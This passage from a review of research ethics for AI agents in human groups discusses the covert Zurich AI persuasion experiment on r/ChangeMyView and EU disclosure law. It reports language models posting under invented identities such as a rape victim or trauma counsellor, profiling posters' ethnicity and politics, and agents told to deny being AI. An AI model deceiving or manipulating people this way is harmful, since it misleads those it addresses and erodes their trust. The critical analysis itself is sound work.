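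Simulated groups may also reach human-like results in a different way from people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three agents with people in 500 group chats. Both discussed the same kind of logic puzzle, in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The table gives the range across eight combinations of models.

| | People | Agents |
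|---|---|---|
| Groups that improved on their members' average first answer | 64% | 30–60% |
| Groups that improved on their best member's first answer | 18% | 7–50% |
| Members who started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one | 20% | 12–79% |
| Average number of turns in the discussion | 28 | 5–13 |

Both people and agents improved on the average first answer more often than on the best one. But the agents followed the majority more than people did, mentioned less of what only one member had noticed, and settled on an answer sooner. The models were fairly small, and larger ones might behave differently. Even so, the results varied widely from model to model, so researchers need human data to know which one to choose.

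Simulations have a more basic problem when they are used to study how people respond to an AI member. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the treatment was a change in the text that participants read, and a model can read the same text. In a mixed group, the treatment is the presence of a machine among people. If language models play the people too, the supposedly all-human control group consists entirely of machines. Their responses to one another may be a poor guide to how people behave, since people chose the opposite road from the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic game.

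Simulated groups are more useful before an experiment. They can show that an agent posts too often, that the chat software fails when two members write at once, or that a hidden-profile task is too easy. Researchers can then fix these problems before they spend money on hundreds of human groups.

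## When may researchers hide AI members from the people they study?

Researchers can justify hiding an AI member from people who have agreed to take part in a study if the risk is small, the research question cannot be answered without deception, and participants learn the truth soon afterwards. Hiding one on a public forum, where nobody has agreed to be studied, is much harder to defend. Researchers from the University of Zurich did this on Reddit in 2024 and 2025, and after a public outcry they decided not to publish their results.

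### What the ordinary rules allow

Psychologists have long accepted some deception. Asch's experiments would not have worked if participants had known that the other group members were his confederates. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the expected value of the study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

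Consent still matters when researchers withhold a fact. For example, a participant might agree to a recorded ten-minute chat with strangers, and to an outside company's software processing the messages, without knowing that the software is also one of the strangers. The participant has knowingly agreed to give up some time and privacy, but has not really consented if they would have refused to talk to a machine. Researchers can estimate how common such objections are by describing the full design to similar people who will not take part.

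Withholding a fact is also different from lying about it. Yan and colleagues told their agents to deny being an AI if accused, so a participant who asked directly would have got a false answer. The software could instead end the session at that point and start the debriefing early. The researchers would lose a few groups this way, and they would have to report how many.

A debriefing has to correct what people wrongly believe about their group. Someone whose AI teammate wrote "whatever" should learn that the program was following instructions. People also need to hear which teammates were human, since participants mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for machines. If an agent argued for one side of an issue, revealing that it was an AI may not undo its influence. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, part of the shift in opinion remained three weeks later. A debriefing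 after hidden persuasion should therefore include the arguments the agent left out.

A participant's data is harder to withdraw from a group discussion than from a questionnaire. If a participant asks the researchers to delete their messages, other members' replies remain and may reveal what the participant wrote. The researchers may have to remove the whole conversation.

The group experiments with undisclosed agents mostly followed the usual pattern. Participants in the survival ranking and the diet debates had signed up for a study and learned about the agents afterwards. Jin and colleagues justify the secrecy by citing expectancy effects, in which people who know that an AI is present have beliefs about its competence and may change how they work. This is a good reason for secrecy when researchers are studying how people respond to an AI they have not noticed, but a weaker one when they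 are studying whether a dismissive teammate harms a discussion, because they could also study that with openly identified agents.

### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The forum has almost four million users and bans undisclosed AI comments.

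From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers used 34 accounts to post comments written by language models. According to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. The reply typically appeared after about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

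In one condition, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, this model's instructions included the false statement that the users "have provided informed consent". The age options began at 18 to 24, so the model could not record that a user was a minor.

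The accounts also used invented identities. The moderators' statement, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), lists those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
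| AI that also had the poster's inferred attributes | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers conclude in their draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had disappeared from the forum. Posters who were not persuaded may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the result. But even if none of the missing posts had led to a delta, the average rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate, assuming the three conditions were similar in size.

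It is less clear what made the comments persuasive. The researchers compared the best of 16 drafts with ordinary human comments, some of which were presumably written in a hurry. A poster may also have given a delta because of an invented experience rather than the argument. Because deltas are public, they do not show whether the poster's private opinion changed or for how long.

### How the university and Reddit responded

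The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson gives a less favourable account in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). According to the spokesperson, the committee reviewed the project in April 2024 and called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's rule on AI and told nobody on the forum until they had collected their data.

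The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it also said that the project gave important insights, the risks were minimal, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Someone who argued with one of the accounts in November could have waited about five months for an explanation, which came from a volunteer moderator. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that its ethics committee would adopt a stricter review process, including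 consulting online communities before an experiment.

### What the accounts wrote

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them. They used a Llama model to label each comment for claims about identity, appeals to authority and cues that encourage mental shortcuts.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93% |
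| Refers to outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
| Appeals to the writer's own experience | 65% |
| Mentions an identity attributed to the poster | 46% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 43% |

The last row matters most for the ethics of the study. If the labels are right, the researchers read and approved more than 600 comments in which an AI claimed an identity it did not have. Some of these claims were probably as bland as "I work in tech", but the rape victim and trauma counsellor personas were evidently part of a common tactic.

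The 46% figure for the poster's identity probably overstates personal targeting. Jaidka and Ahmed define targeting as a reference to characteristics of the person addressed, but some of their examples mention "teenagers" or "American tourists" only because the discussion was about those groups.

They also report that the comments often encouraged faulty reasoning, for instance by using a vivid case as evidence that something is common (44%). They single out confirmation bias as especially frequent, although it ranks fifth of eight in their results, at 24%. Two people checked 400 of the model's labels for faulty reasoning and mostly agreed with them, but the researchers had used the same examples to improve the model's instructions.

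Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counterarguments contain no appeal to authority, so the AI comments seem to have been unusual. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from other discussions. The release also does not give each comment's condition, so readers cannot tell whether the invented identities helped to earn deltas.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough and that auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. Their conclusion is reasonable for selective use of sources, which an AI label does not reveal. But a label would have worked quite well against the invented experiences, since a reader who knows the writer is a machine also knows it has never counselled anyone.

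### Was the secrecy necessary?

The researchers' best argument is that a warning would have changed what they wanted to measure. People who secretly run AI accounts to sway opinion do not announce them, and paid participants in a laboratory know that someone is watching. The draft reports that no forum user said they suspected the comments came from an AI, which is useful to anyone who has to protect a forum. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but maintained that the topic was important enough to make the study necessary.

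The people exposed to the risk, however, had no say in whether it was worth taking. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2025) argues that the study wronged the people it may have manipulated, the marginalised groups its accounts impersonated, the forum, and other researchers, who depend on public trust. It adds that companies use such scandals as a reason to restrict independent research.

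The forum would have been harmed even if no individual poster had been. People go to r/ChangeMyView to find out what other people think. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of trust, but an ethics review that considers only the risk of trauma to individuals will miss it.

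The argument from necessity also applies to only part of what the researchers did. Testing covert AI requires hiding the AI, but not inventing a story of rape or profiling somebody's ethnicity and politics. The success rate was only about one percentage point higher with the profiles, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the researchers could not have known this beforehand. The false stories made the results harder to interpret.

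Secrecy also weakened the science. Without consent, the researchers could not ask posters about their private opinions or contact them a month later. As forum members pointed out, they also could not be sure that all the posters were people.

The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators might well have refused, but a probable refusal is a reason to look for another forum or design rather than to go ahead without asking.

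### Designs that need less deception

Researchers can tell everyone that some members *may* be AI agents without saying which ones, as Chen and colleagues did in the tangram game. If participants get this warning before being randomly assigned to groups, it is true even for those who end up in an all-human group, and all-human and mixed groups receive the same warning. But such a warning can make people more suspicious, although it seemed to change little in the partner-choice game.

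Researchers can also ask people to agree in advance to an unspecified deception. The consent form might say that the researchers will withhold some information about the study or the other participants until the end. US federal rules exempt some short, harmless experiments from full review, but an experiment that misleads people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to be misled. Such an agreement respects people's choice more than silence does, but it has limits. For example, it doesn't allow researchers to secretly profile the political views of someone who agreed only to be misled about a teammate.

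Velez and colleagues show that researchers can obtain consent and still study covert persuasion over a long period. Their participants agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, and used a chatbot on the researchers' own platform for about three months. The software alerted the researchers to unsafe conversations. The general warning evidently did not reveal the hidden persuasion. Participants in the stealth condition rated the chatbot only 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people with an unmodified chatbot did, while the difference for the openly persuasive conversation was 1.55.

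This approach is expensive, and the people who agree to it may be unusual. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100. The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. Participants also knew they were using a chatbot, so the study did not test a hidden AI member in a group. A similar study of groups could recruit people to a private discussion forum for several months, warn them at the start that some members might be AI agents, and wait for the warning to fade from their minds.

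Researchers can study some questions without deceiving anyone. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything. Such a test can compare the quality of arguments, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes another approach, in which researchers simulated a whole social network with GPT-4o agents. One of the researchers, Petter Törnberg, concedes that this is not a "perfect solution" because the models have biases of their own.

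### What European law requires

In the European Union, hiding an AI has also been a legal question since 2 August 2026, when the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told no later than the first interaction, so a debriefing afterwards would come too late.

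The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed only some of the duties in Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The main postponement was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add them. That deadline has also passed. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

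Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built for one laboratory experiment fits this description well, but a commercial chatbot that a researcher adds to a group unchanged does not, because its developer made it for general use. The exemption is also doubtful on a public forum, since the agent's comments stay there and influence readers who have nothing to do with the study.

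Researchers who qualify for the exemption must still follow data protection law, which gives special protection to information about ethnic origin and political opinions. Under the Act's preamble, research should also meet recognised ethical standards, so the exemption leaves ethics committees to decide about deception. The committee at Zurich gave sensible advice but could not enforce it.

The duties in Article 50 concern AI systems and do not require anyone to disclose an experiment. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research wants regulators to support such disclosure whoever runs the experiment, and cites Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act as a law with useful transparency provisions. It believes companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments on the public, with even less oversight than scientists have.
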